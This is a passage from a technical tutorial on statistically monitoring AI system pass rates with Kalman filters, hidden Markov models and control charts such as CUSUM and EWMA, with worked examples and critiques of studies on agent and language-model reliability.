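$$x_{t+1} = F x_t + v_t, \qquad y_t = H x_t + w_t, \qquad F = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

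The first row of $F$ adds the slope to the level, and the second carries the slope forward. $H$ picks out the level, since the score doesn't measure the slope directly. If $V$ and $W$ are the covariance matrices of the two noises, the variance and gain become

$$\bar P_t = F P_{t-1} F^\top + V, \qquad K_t = \bar P_t H^\top \left(H \bar P_t H^\top + W\right)^{-1}.$$

The gain now has two entries, so each innovation corrects both the level and the slope. The same equations can track the pass rates of five areas at once, and the off-diagonal entries of $W$ can represent a server disturbance that affects all five.

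Adding a slope lets the filter follow a real trend faster, but it also makes forecasts riskier. The forecast for $h$ days ahead is the level plus $h$ times the slope, so the effect of an error in the slope grows with the horizon. Without a slope, the forecast is the current level at every horizon. The slope of a straight line fitted to ten daily scores has a standard error of 0.23 points a day. In a forecast two weeks ahead, that alone gives a standard error of about three points, even if the true rate never moves.

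On a day with no score, the filter skips the correction but still adds $q$ to the variance. After a week without scores, the estimate's standard deviation has grown from 1.0 to 1.6 points, and the filter applies a gain of 0.40 to the next score. If no days are missing but a run is cut short at 50 probes, the noise variance is four times as large and the gain falls to 0.06. Exponential smoothing with a fixed weight would use 0.21 in both cases. Skipping the correction assumes that scores go missing for reasons unrelated to the pass rate. If an overloaded server both loses probes and degrades answers, the worst days will be missing from the record.

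Pass counts are not really Gaussian. A logistic version of the filter lets the log-odds $\eta_t$ wander and treats the number of passes as a binomial count with probability

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta_t}}.$$

The update has no exact formula, so the usual method, a Laplace approximation, replaces the true distribution with a Gaussian centred on its peak. With 200 probes and a rate around 90%, the logistic and ordinary filters barely differ, and a score of 84% moves both estimates to 88.7%. The choice matters much more at 99%, where the standard deviation of the daily score is only 0.7 points and an ordinary filter still set to 2.1 would treat a real fall as noise. An ordinary filter can also produce an estimate above 100%, which the logistic version cannot. But the logistic version's binomial noise model assumes independent responses, so the operator has to add variance for disturbances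 that affect a whole run.

### Checking the innovations

The innovations are an indirect check on the estimate. If the model is right, each innovation divided by its predicted standard deviation, $e_t/\sqrt{S_t}$, has mean zero and variance one, and successive values are uncorrelated. Over 60 days, the correlation between successive values should usually be within 0.26 of zero, and the average of their squares between about 0.63 and 1.37.

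The pattern of a failure suggests its cause. If the innovations are positively correlated, the estimate follows the scores too slowly, so $q$ is too small relative to $r$. If they are negatively correlated, the estimate reacts too strongly to noise. If they are uncorrelated but too large, the gain is about right and both noise levels are too small.

These checks take months of daily scores. If the rate moves by one point a day but the operator assumes 0.5, the correlation is about 0.21, and the operator needs about three months to distinguish it from zero. If the rate doesn't move at all, the correlation is −0.11 and the operator needs about a year.

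An error in the rule of movement can do more damage than a wrong noise level. Shlezinger and Eldar simulated a state with two entries and gave the filter noisy observations of the first. The filter used the matrix

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which describes a level and a slope with a time step of 0.1. When the data came from the same model, the filter tracked the state well. The team then generated data with this matrix rotated by 0.01 radians, a little over half a degree, and the estimates drifted noticeably away from the truth. Multiplying out the rotation shows why. At each step, the slope now depends on about 1% of the level, a link that the filter's model leaves out. The resulting error has the same cause at every step, so it accumulates where noise would average out.

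Innovations can also show when a filter needs to be refitted. *Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studies filters in which a neural network computes the gain. A second network uses features related to the innovations to estimate whether the filter still suits the system. Its output controls how much the first network retrains, and neither network requires the true state after the change. In simulations with abrupt and gradual changes, this selective retraining gave better estimates than no retraining or continuous retraining.

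### Letting a clinical model's correction drift

A Kalman filter can also track the correction that a model needs. Suppose a hospital's model gives a group of patients a 20% risk of a disease and only 10% turn out to have it. The hospital can leave the model alone and pass its output through a second, much smaller model:

$$\text{corrected risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_0 + \theta_1 z)}}.$$

If $z$ is the log-odds of the original risk, then setting $\theta_0 = 0$ and $\theta_1 = 1$ leaves that risk unchanged. The state is now the pair of coefficients, and the observations are the patients' diagnoses.

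*Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of updating such coefficients. Bayesian logistic regression (BLR) treats them as unknown but constant. Its variant MarBLR gives them a fixed chance of shifting by a random amount at each step. Long quiet periods with occasional jumps describe software updates better than small daily movements do. But after $T$ steps there are $2^T$ possible histories of shifts, too many to compute, so MarBLR uses a Laplace approximation for each update and a Kalman filter that merges the histories as it goes.

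In the first simulation, 500 patients arrived one at a time while the relation between their characteristics and the disease shifted. The team measured calibration with an index on which zero is perfect. The uncorrected model averaged 0.910, BLR 0.346 and MarBLR 0.301. When MarBLR applied a single correction to everyone, it was better calibrated for the group that made up 80% of patients (0.176) than for the other 20% (0.590). Using separate coefficients for the two groups improved the smaller group's index to 0.498 but worsened the larger group's to 0.233.

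When the correction also used ten patient variables, the advantage of drifting coefficients disappeared. Even in a simulation where repeated shifts gradually degraded the original model, BLR's index was 0.277 and MarBLR's was 0.281, compared with 0.979 with no correction. A model whose coefficients can drift requires more to be estimated from the same patients, and noise can cancel the benefit of letting them drift.

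The team also used records of 108,002 hospital admissions between 2012 and 2020 to predict chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease. Diagnoses became less common over the period, so the original model increasingly overstated the risk. Correcting its output improved the index from 1.526 to 0.693 with BLR and 0.450 with MarBLR. The ability to rank patients by risk hardly changed, as expected from a correction that mostly shifts every risk in the same direction. When the team added a second model and refitted it regularly on all earlier data, BLR reached 0.429 and MarBLR 0.482. MarBLR's drifting coefficients thus helped most when no model was being refitted. Feng and colleagues consider the simpler BLR sufficient in most settings.

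Both methods have a guarantee that holds for any sequence of data. Averaged over the whole period, the corrected predictions can be worse than the original model's only by a margin that the operator limits in advance. In most of these experiments, the limit was 5% of the original model's initial loss. For MarBLR, the bound includes a term that does not shrink as data accumulate, because the method allows for change. The guarantee covers only the average, so a correction can do harm for a while, especially early on. It also assumes that the recorded diagnoses are correct, which may not be true if doctors act on the predictions.

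### Trials on language-model agents

There is little direct evidence that Kalman filters help to monitor language models. Two 2026 trials tested related methods on agents, but neither tracked a pass rate on fixed probes.

*Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Barak Or, February 2026) applies the idea of an innovation to an agent that searches for passages to answer a question. The agent keeps a list of numbers summarising its current reasoning. At each step, the monitor converts the retrieved passage into a similar list and measures how much the directions of the two lists differ. It squares this difference, averages it over three steps and compares the average with a threshold from undisturbed runs. The method has no noise model and doesn't compute a gain from variances, so it is not a Kalman filter as defined by the equations above.

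The experiment had 120 runs of 30 steps each. From the fifth step on, the search tool returned results for a query from a different question. The monitor detected the fault in 79.2% of runs, after 7.8 steps on average. The study gives no false-alarm rate for undisturbed runs, so we can't tell whether 79.2% is good. For a comparison agent without the recovery controls, the detection rate was only 7%. That agent kept adapting to whatever it retrieved, and as its summary moved towards the wrong passages, the innovations shrank, much as they do when a Kalman filter's estimate catches up with a drop.

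*ADE-PRF* (Liu, July 2026) reports a 15-day trial by a company in Shanghai. The trial covered six agents according to the paper's summary, but four according to its description of the dataset. Software combined 20 signals, such as response times, repeated tool calls and failed output checks, into a health score from 0 to 100. It then forecast the score using a Kalman filter that extrapolates a level and a slope, an exponential method, and a mixture of the two.

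Over 13,446 forecasts for eight hours ahead, the Kalman filter missed by 2.16 points on average. The exponential method missed by 1.23, the same average error as assuming that the score would not change. The Kalman filter predicted a rise 99.7% of the time, but the score fell in 76.8% of cases. Liu credits the exponential method with getting the direction right 76.8% of the time, but it predicted a fall every time. Its accuracy therefore equals the share of falls and is no evidence that it could tell falls from rises in advance.

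Liu attributes the Kalman filter's optimistic forecasts to a tendency to predict stable or rising scores. A wrong slope is a natural explanation, which the results at other horizons can test. If the slope were too high by a constant amount and nothing else were wrong, the average error would grow in proportion to the horizon.

| Horizon | Kalman forecast minus actual score | Exponential forecast minus actual score | Distance between forecasts, per hour |
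|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | +0.41 | −0.03 | 0.22 |
| 8 hours | +2.03 | +0.48 | 0.19 |
| 24 hours | +2.40 | −2.16 | 0.19 |

The Kalman filter's error fails this test because it grows fivefold between 2 and 8 hours but hardly at all between 8 and 24, when a constant slope error would have tripled it. The gap between the two forecasts does grow steadily, by about 0.2 points an hour, as it would if they followed straight lines with different slopes. The trend therefore explains why the methods disagree, but it doesn't make the Kalman filter less accurate than the exponential method at every horizon. At 24 hours, the Kalman filter was too high by about as much as the exponential method was too low, and their average absolute errors were almost identical. The 24-hour figures come from only 1,053 forecasts, so they may also cover a different mix of days than the figures for shorter horizons.

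The slope was positive 99.7% of the time while the score mostly fell. This suggests a fault in the settings or the software, since a working filter would have revised the slope downwards. A filter without a slope would have predicted roughly no change, and its error should have been close to 1.23. The trial is therefore evidence against this trend forecast, but only weak evidence about Kalman filters in general.

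Liu describes tuning the filter's noise levels by checking its innovations, but this check could easily miss the fault. If a score arrives every minute, a slope error of 0.2 points an hour adds only about 0.003 points to each innovation. Anyone who plans to act on eight-hour forecasts should compare them with the scores observed eight hours later.

The trial also contained few serious faults. The score changed by five points or more in only 88 of the 13,446 eight-hour cases. In those cases, the exponential method missed by an average of 5.95 points, slightly more than the 5.87 points by which assuming no change missed.

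## Inferring a system's mode with a hidden Markov model

The Kalman filter needs several days to catch up with a sudden six-point drop, but a hidden Markov model (HMM) allows for jumps. Suppose it has two modes, with pass rates of 90% and 84%, and a 1% chance each night of falling into the worse one. Two successive scores of 168 out of 200 raise the probability of the worse mode to 24% and then to 91%. However, the operator has to describe the modes in advance. If the true rate settles at 87%, a typical score of 174 is about equally likely in both modes, so the mode probabilities swing with random variation in the scores.

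### Modes, transitions and emissions

An HMM needs a list of modes and two sets of probabilities. The *transition probability* $a_{ij}$ is the chance that a system in mode $i$ will be in mode $j$ at the next step. The *emission probability* $b_j(y)$ is the chance of observing $y$ when the system is in mode $j$.

For example, an agent might work through a series of tasks, passing or failing each one. It fails 5% of them when healthy and 40% when degraded. After each task, a healthy agent becomes degraded with probability 0.01, and a degraded one recovers with probability 0.05. If the agent stays in mode $i$ with probability $a_{ii}$ after each task, the mode lasts $1/(1-a_{ii})$ tasks on average, so healthy periods average 100 tasks and degraded ones 20. In the long run, the agent is degraded a sixth of the time and fails 10.8% of its tasks.

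If the agent's failures were independent, a 10.8% failure rate would give it a 10% chance of completing the next 20 tasks without a failure. With the two modes, the chance is 26% because failures cluster. Over a long record, clustering also makes the standard error of the agent's measured failure rate about 2.6 times what the formula for independent tasks gives.

### The forward algorithm by hand

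The observer sees only passes and failures, and many sequences of modes could have produced them. With two modes and 20 tasks there are already more than a million. The forward algorithm avoids listing them. It keeps one number per mode, $\alpha_t(j)$, the joint probability of all outcomes so far and of being in mode $j$ now:

$$\alpha_t(j) = b_j(y_t) \sum_i \alpha_{t-1}(i)\, a_{ij}.$$

The work grows with the number of tasks times the square of the number of modes, whereas the work of listing every sequence would grow exponentially with the number of tasks (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). Dividing each $\alpha_t(j)$ by the sum over all modes gives the filter's probability for each mode.

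Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of being degraded before it starts, and its first four outcomes are fail, fail, pass, fail. The predicted probability that it is degraded during the first task is

$$0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0194.$$

The first task fails, so the updated probability is

$$\frac{0.0194 \times 0.40}{0.0194 \times 0.40 + 0.9806 \times 0.05} \approx 0.14.$$

Repeating the two steps gives the third and fourth columns below.

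| Task | Outcome | Degraded, predicted | Degraded, after the outcome | Degraded, given all four outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fail | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| 2 | Fail | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Pass | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| 4 | Fail | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

A failure multiplies the odds of degradation by 8, and a pass multiplies them by 0.63. Cancelling one failure therefore takes between four and five passes, so the single pass at task 3 lowers the probability only a little.

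An operator rarely knows the transition probabilities exactly. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) defines an interval HMM, which gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound. If the chance of degrading is between 0.005 and 0.02 per task, the final probability in the example is between 0.80 and 0.89. After the first failure, the range is 0.10 to 0.19, so the operator can't tell whether the probability has crossed an alarm threshold of 0.15.

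### Looking back at earlier tasks

The last column of the table holds the smoothed estimates, which also use later outcomes. A second recursion runs backwards from the final task:

$$\beta_t(i) = \sum_j a_{ij}\, b_j(y_{t+1})\, \beta_{t+1}(j), \qquad \beta_T(i) = 1.$$

The smoothed probability of mode $j$ at task $t$ is proportional to $\alpha_t(j)\,\beta_t(j)$. For the first task it is 0.79, whereas the filtered probability at the time was only 0.14. Someone deciding which of the agent's finished tasks to redo should use the smoothed figures.

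The Viterbi algorithm finds the single most likely sequence of modes. It replaces the sum in the forward recursion with a maximum and records which earlier mode each maximum came from. For the four outcomes, the most likely sequence is degraded throughout, with a probability of 78%, and the second most likely is healthy throughout, with 14%. The most likely sequence can change completely when one more outcome arrives. A live display of it would have shown degraded throughout after two tasks, healthy throughout after three, and degraded throughout again after four. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026), a tutorial on records of test-takers' actions, suggests using the probabilities of the modes when uncertainty about them matters.

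### Where the numbers come from

When engineers know how often a system breaks and how long repairs take, they can set the transition probabilities directly. Otherwise, they usually estimate them with the Baum-Welch algorithm. It starts from a guess, computes the smoothed probability of each mode at every step, and treats these probabilities as fractional counts. For example, the new failure rate for the degraded mode is the sum of that mode's smoothed probabilities over the failed tasks, divided by their sum over all tasks. The algorithm re-estimates the transition probabilities in the same way from expected numbers of switches, then repeats the cycle. No cycle lowers the likelihood of the data, but the algorithm can stop at a poor solution, so analysts run it from many starting points.

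Four outcomes are far too few for this. One round of fitting on the example would raise the degraded mode's failure rate from 40% to 75% and the healthy mode's from 5% to 76%, so the names "degraded" and "healthy" would no longer describe the modes. The labels of fitted modes are also arbitrary, since swapping them leaves the likelihood unchanged. An operator who refits the model every month has to match the modes by their failure rates, because "mode 2" in May could be "mode 1" in June.

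Bayesian sampling gives a range of plausible parameters instead of the single set that Baum-Welch produces. A common version, Gibbs sampling, alternates between drawing a sequence of modes given the current parameters and drawing parameters given that sequence. After thousands of rounds, the spread of the draws measures the uncertainty.

### How many modes?

Adding a mode nearly always improves the fit to past data, so analysts charge for the extra parameters. With log-likelihood $\ln L$, $p$ parameters and $T$ observations, two common criteria are

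$$\mathrm{AIC} = -2\ln L + 2p, \qquad \mathrm{BIC} = -2\ln L + p\ln T,$$

and the model with the lowest value wins. For passes and failures, a model with $K$ modes has $K$ failure rates and $K(K-1)$ free transition probabilities. Going from two modes to three adds five parameters. With 1,000 tasks, the third mode has to raise the log-likelihood by 5 to satisfy AIC and by about 17 to satisfy BIC.

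These penalties assume that one of the candidate models has the right form. Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) tested what happens when no candidate has the right form in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*. They simulated animals with two modes of movement, added a complication that the fitted HMMs did not include, and used the criteria to select a number of modes from two to five. Each row below covers 100 simulated series of 5,000 observations each.

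| Complication | BIC chose two modes | AIC chose two modes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 37% |
| Outliers in 0.5% of observations | 30% | 0% |
| Switching depends on the time of day | 14% | 0% |
| Individuals differ | 79% | 3% |
| Durations do not follow the Markov pattern | 0% | 0% |
| Observations are correlated within a mode | 5% | 0% |

The surplus modes absorb whatever structure the model leaves out. These complications all have counterparts in AI systems. Server load follows the time of day, users differ, and faults that last until the nightly restart don't have the distribution of durations that a Markov chain implies. A third mode in the fitted model may therefore reflect only the evening rise in load.

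The criteria can also choose too few modes. *Conflict and Computation on Wikipedia* (2015) simulated 10,731 observations from a known eight-mode model and refitted the model to them. Both criteria tended to undercount the modes, BIC more so, and AIC found all eight nearly half the time. The fitted model had the right form, so the criteria probably undercounted because some modes were too rare or too alike to tell apart.

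Pohle and colleagues doubt that any formal rule will reliably give a sensible number of modes, so they choose the number according to the model's purpose. If the aim is to forecast, extra modes do little harm. If people will act on the names of the modes, it is better to have fewer modes and a slightly worse fit, or to build the time of day into the model. There is no number to choose when the modes are defined beforehand. Jacobs, Edwards and colleagues used two modes, healthy and faulty, in *Gas Turbine Engine Condition Monitoring Using Gaussian Mixture and Hidden Markov Models*, and epidemiologists have similarly divided influenza records into epidemic and ordinary weeks.

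### Do language models slip into bad modes during a session?

*Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on language models. Reliability estimates usually treat test questions as independent, but in a long conversation an early mistake stays in the context and may cause later ones. The team gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 a long series of tasks without clearing the conversation. One conversation covered two reading-comprehension datasets, BoolQ and RACE-H (labelled "reasoning" in the paper), and another covered two programming datasets, DS-1000 and MBPP. Each mode had a separate success rate for each dataset, so a difference in difficulty alone would not look like a change of mode.

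To choose the number of modes, the team fitted each model to the first 70% of a session and measured the probability it assigned to the remaining outcomes. They chose three modes for Claude's reasoning and GPT-5.2's coding, and one for the other two sessions. One mode means the outcomes are independent, apart from the difference between datasets.

The evidence for three modes is very weak. For Claude's reasoning, the log probability of the held-out sequence was −72.215 with three modes and −72.427 with one, so the three-mode model gave the whole sequence only 1.24 times as much probability as the one-mode model. For GPT-5.2's coding, the ratio was 1.31. By comparison, a single failure in the healthy-or-degraded example favours one mode over the other by a factor of 8.

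The three modes fitted to Claude's reasoning had success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%, and the transition probabilities imply that they last about 45, 21 and 16 tasks. An agent that switched at these rates would succeed on only about 69% of tasks in the long run, while the study's estimate for the next task is 89%. The two figures can differ because the second depends on the mode in which the session ended, but a gap of 20 points suggests that the data give only rough estimates of the weaker modes.

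Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues conclude that ignoring dependence may make reliability estimates overconfident. For Claude's coding, with one mode, the HMM and a model of independent outcomes gave nearly the same distribution. For its reasoning, the HMM's was clearly wider, with a 95% interval of 21.8 percentage points. The study shows the real-data comparison as curves, but it gives widths for both models on simulated data:

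| Simulated outcomes | Interval, independence model | Interval, three-mode HMM |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 2.4 points | 16.2 points |
| Independent | 2.6 points | 14.6 points |

Even when the outcomes were independent, the HMM's interval was more than five times as wide, and its estimate had a larger error (0.0217 compared with 0.0080). A wide interval from a three-mode model is therefore not evidence that the outcomes depend on each other.

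The test of task order supports the same conclusion. The team shuffled Claude's outcomes, which destroys any real sequence of modes, then refitted the HMM with three modes. If dependence between tasks had caused the wide interval, shuffling should have narrowed it, but the interval widened slightly, from 21.8 to 22.8 points. Shuffling whole blocks of tasks gave a width of 20.5 points. Most of the width seems to come from fitting three modes.

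The principle behind the study is sound, as the 2.6-fold standard error in the earlier example shows, and in the dependent simulation the HMM predicted held-out outcomes far better than the independence model. The real sessions showed no similar gain. A stronger test would compare the predictive gain in the original order with the gain in many shuffled orders. It would also ask the same questions in the same order in fresh conversations, because RACE-H includes several questions about the same passage and failures could cluster there without any memory. The team presents the sessions as a proof of concept, not as evidence about ordinary use.

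### Modes in training runs

Researchers had already fitted HMMs to neural network training, where they could check the modes against a known outcome. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (2023), Hu, Chen and colleagues trained small networks 40 times per task with different random seeds. At each checkpoint they reduced the weights to 14 statistics, such as their average size and spread. They then fitted an HMM to the sequences of statistics, chose the number of modes by BIC, and mapped the transitions that occurred between modes.

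On modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113), some runs went straight from the first mode to the one with low error. Others went through extra modes and needed thousands more passes over the data. Hu and colleagues call a mode a *detour* if some runs skip it and time spent in it is associated with slower learning. The share of time in each mode explained 98% of the variation in learning time on this task. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a run that learns late necessarily spends a smaller share of its time in the final, successful mode. Hu and colleagues also note that the regression is not a forecast.

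Their interventions are better evidence that the modes reflect something real about training. Adding a standard stabilising layer and using smaller batches made the network learn about 30 times faster and removed the detours from the map. All 40 runs of an image classifier had followed one path, but removing stabilising components made the map fork. Runs that took one branch needed 3,530 steps on average, and runs that took the other needed 7,260.

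*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) applied the method to 50 training runs of language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. With five modes, 48 runs moved through the map in order. The other two, both of the largest size, jumped back to earlier modes. They were also the only runs with spikes in error and unusually low final accuracy. Both left the normal path well before their scores fell, so the departure could serve as an early warning. However, reliable predictions of final performance required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much computation by stopping a bad run.

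The newest application is to data that changes over time. In *Latent States in Neural Networks*, Guan (2026) trained separate classifiers on successive periods of Reddit posts and Yelp reviews, then fitted an HMM to each dataset's sequence of classifier weights. The HMMs identified 11 modes in 35 periods of Reddit posts and 15 in 56 periods of reviews. Classifiers did better on data from other periods in the same mode than on data from periods in different modes, although the HMMs were fitted without these performance results.

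Guan also cut the timeline into the same number of equal blocks, a comparison that every such study should include. On the Reddit data, the advantage in F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.109 within a mode and 0.104 within an equal block. On Yelp, the figures were 0.018 and 0.017. The equal blocks captured nearly all of the advantage. Guan attributes this to a few large shifts that dominate each timeline, which any division into consecutive blocks is likely to catch. A smaller advantage within a mode remained when Guan compared only pairs of periods that were equally far apart in time. The modes also followed changes in the mix of labels more closely than they followed distances between the weights, and an operator who has the labels can count them directly.

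These studies suggest three checks on a fitted mode when monitoring a deployed system. The mode should predict something the fit didn't use, predict it better than a crude split of the same record does, and respond when someone changes its supposed cause.

### Modes that nobody has seen

An HMM's probabilities always add up to one over the modes defined in the model. So if a new kind of fault appears, the model assigns it to whichever of those modes fits best, even if the fit is poor, and often gives that mode a high probability.

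Smyth faced this problem in the early 1990s while monitoring a 34-metre NASA antenna that tracks spacecraft, as described in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*. A neural network read the motor sensors every four seconds and gave probabilities for normal operation and three common faults. An HMM linked these readings over time. Thousands of rarer faults were possible, so Smyth added a fifth mode, "unknown", whose emission distribution was flat over a bounded range of sensor values. He set the transition probabilities from engineering knowledge. He assumed that known faults would last an hour on average, or 900 readings, which requires a 99.9% chance of staying in the mode at each step, and that unknown faults would last ten seconds, which requires a 60% chance.

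In an hour-long trial, engineers introduced two known faults. The HMM gave much steadier estimates than the network alone, which produced many potential false alarms. Between the eighth and tenth minutes, before either fault, the monitor reported the unknown mode. The raw data later showed large, unplanned disturbances. Without this fifth mode, the system had also detected a problem but had labelled it as one of the known faults. Smyth then left known faults out of the training data, and in every case the monitor classified them as unknown.

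The same device works for the 200 daily probes. The operator can add an unknown mode in which every score from 0 to 200 is equally likely. A score of 150 is then more than 60 times as likely in the unknown mode as at a pass rate of 85%. A perfect 200 also points to the unknown mode, and the likely cause is a broken marking script. The weak point is that the flat distribution is a guess. If the operator restricts it to scores from 100 to 200, every score in that range counts almost twice as strongly towards "unknown". A new fault that leaves the pass rate at 90% still looks healthy, whatever modes the model has.

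An operator may have no examples of faults, as is common with a newly released system. Smyth and Mellstrom (1993), in *Failure Monitoring in Dynamic Systems*, showed that an HMM monitor can be built without them. Lee, Li and Ni, in *Online Degradation Assessment and Adaptive Fault Detection Using Modified Hidden Markov Model*, extend the HMM when a new fault occurs. They use statistical process control from manufacturing to detect that a machine has left its known modes, and then add the fault as a new mode.

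## Detecting that behaviour has changed

A change-point detector can catch a fault that nobody has described in advance. Raising its alarm threshold lengthens both the time between false alarms and the delay in detecting a real change. A fair comparison of detectors therefore sets them to have similar times between false alarms, then compares their delays.

The test case here is a lasting fall in the true pass rate from 90% to 87.9%. This drop of 2.1 points is one standard deviation of the daily score on 200 probes. After the fall, the system would still pass 180 or more of the probes about one day in five.

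### Three control charts

Quality-control engineers call their detectors control charts. The charts below all use the day's shortfall, measured in standard deviations:

$$z_t = \frac{90 - y_t}{2.1}.$$

The Shewhart chart tests each score separately. In its usual three-sigma form, it raises an alarm when $z_t$ is above 3 or below −3, which here means a score below 83.6% or above 96.4%. A Gaussian score is outside these limits on 0.27% of normal days, so the false-alarm interval is 370 days. After the fall, the daily chance of an alarm is only 2.3%, so the average delay is 44 days. SigmaXL, a statistics program, gives 370.4 and 43.89. Pass counts are slightly skewed, so on 200 real probes the false-alarm interval would be nearer 295 days, and most false alarms would be for low scores.

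CUSUM keeps a running total of the shortfalls:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k).$$

A CUSUM chart raises an alarm when its running total $C_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ makes the total fall back towards zero while the system is healthy. The total can't go below zero, so months of good scores can't offset a later fall in scores. A second total, with the sign of $z_t$ reversed, detects rises.

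The usual allowance is half the shift that the operator wants to catch, because this makes CUSUM a sum of log-likelihood ratios, up to a constant factor. For Gaussian scores and a fall of $\delta$ standard deviations, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between "changed" and "unchanged" is $\delta(z_t - \delta/2)$, which is $\delta$ times the amount CUSUM adds at each step. An operator can also sum log-likelihood ratios for pass counts directly. In a test for a fall from 90% to 85%, each failed probe adds 0.405 to the total and each pass subtracts 0.057, so a score of 175 or less out of 200 raises the total and a higher score lowers it.

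The Page-Hinkley test, common in software for data streams, lets the sum fall below zero and compares it with its lowest value so far:

$$S_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}(z_i - k), \qquad \text{alarm when } S_t - \min_{0 \le j \le t} S_j > h.$$

With the same baseline, the Page-Hinkley test raises its first alarm on the same day as CUSUM. However, most software versions replace the fixed baseline with the average of all scores so far. The operator then doesn't have to set a baseline, but the average includes scores from after the change. If a system degrades on its eleventh day, the average has moved halfway to the new rate by the twentieth.

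The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart smooths the shortfalls and sets limits on the result:

$$Z_t = \lambda z_t + (1-\lambda) Z_{t-1}, \qquad \text{alarm when } |Z_t| > L\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}}.$$

The square root is the standard deviation of $Z_t$ once the chart has been running for a while. The smoothing is the same as in the Kalman filter with a constant gain, so an operator who already runs the filter can turn it into a detector by adding limits. With a weight of 0.2, limits about 2.1 points either side of 90% give a false-alarm interval of 500 days. That figure assumes a healthy system stays at exactly 90%. If the healthy rate wanders by half a point a day, as in the Kalman example, it will typically be 2.1 points from 90% after 18 days. If the operator doesn't want alarms for slow wandering, the detector should run on the filter's innovations, which respond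 mainly to jumps.

### A short run by hand

*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) uses a simulated series of 19 observations whose mean shifts by about one standard deviation after the tenth. The table shows part of that series, converted to scores on the 200 probes so that the shift appears as a fall. The CUSUM has an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, and the EWMA chart has a weight of 0.25 and a limit of 1.13.

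| Day | Score | Shortfall $z_t$ | CUSUM total | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 176 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 184 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.14 |
| 11 | 175 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 178 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.27 |
| 13 | 169 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 0.86 |
| 14 | 177 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 0.82 |
| 15 | 175 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 172 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 1.17 |

On day 13, for example, CUSUM adds 2.6 − 0.5 = 2.1 to the previous total of 0.7. Both charts raise an alarm on day 16, the sixth day after the fall. No shortfall reaches 3, so a three-sigma chart never raises an alarm in this series. The CUSUM total was last at zero on day 10, which also gives a rough date for the change.

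### How the charts compare

The next table gives the average number of days until an alarm. The CUSUM and EWMA figures come from Lucas and Saccucci, who chose an EWMA weight of 0.133 and set the EWMA limits to match CUSUM's false-alarm interval. The Shewhart figures follow from the Gaussian distribution.

| Fall in the true pass rate | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false-alarm interval) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
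| 1.1 points (0.5 SD) | 155 | 38.0 | 33.3 |
| 2.1 points (1 SD) | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| 4.2 points (2 SD) | 6.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 6.4 points (3 SD) | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects the one-standard-deviation fall about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and also raises fewer false alarms. For the same CUSUM settings, JMP, another statistics program, calculates an average of 465.44 scores before a false alarm and 10.38 before the fall is detected. The Shewhart chart is faster only for large falls, which it can catch from a single score. An operator who wants to catch both small and large falls quickly can add wide Shewhart limits to a CUSUM or EWMA chart. For an EWMA chart, Lucas and Saccucci suggest setting these limits at 4 to 4.5 standard deviations, so that they add few false alarms.

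If a detector averages 465 days between false alarms, the chance of at least one in a year is about 54%. This is because the times between false alarms vary almost as widely as they would if each day had the same small chance of a false alarm.

Lucas and Saccucci found little practical difference between CUSUM and EWMA. However, good scores can leave an EWMA of the shortfalls near its lower limit just before the pass rate falls, so it takes longer to reach the upper limit. In that worst case, the delay for a one-standard-deviation fall is 13.3 days instead of 10.1. CUSUM avoids this because its total for falls never goes below zero.

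They also recommend a head start for a chart that restarts after a repair, since the repair may not have worked. Starting the CUSUM totals at half the threshold cuts the detection delay from 10.4 to 6.4 days if the fault is still there. The time between false alarms drops only from 465 to 430 days, because on a healthy system the totals soon fall back to zero.

A popular alternative is to add more rules to a Shewhart chart, such as an alarm after a long run of scores on one side of the baseline. In SigmaXL's simulation, eight such rules together give a delay of 9.7 days and a false-alarm interval of about 88 days. An EWMA chart tuned for this shift has a delay of 7.0 days and a false-alarm interval of 100 days.

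### The limit on detection delay

Gary Lorden proved that the delay can't be made arbitrarily short for a given false-alarm interval. As Xie and colleagues set out the result, when the false-alarm interval $A$ is long, the best possible worst-case delay is approximately

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln A}{D}, \qquad D = \int f_1(y) \ln\frac{f_1(y)}{f_0(y)}\,dy.$$

Here $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the distributions of scores before and after the change. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$ is the average log-likelihood ratio of one observation after the change, and measures how much information each observation gives about the change.

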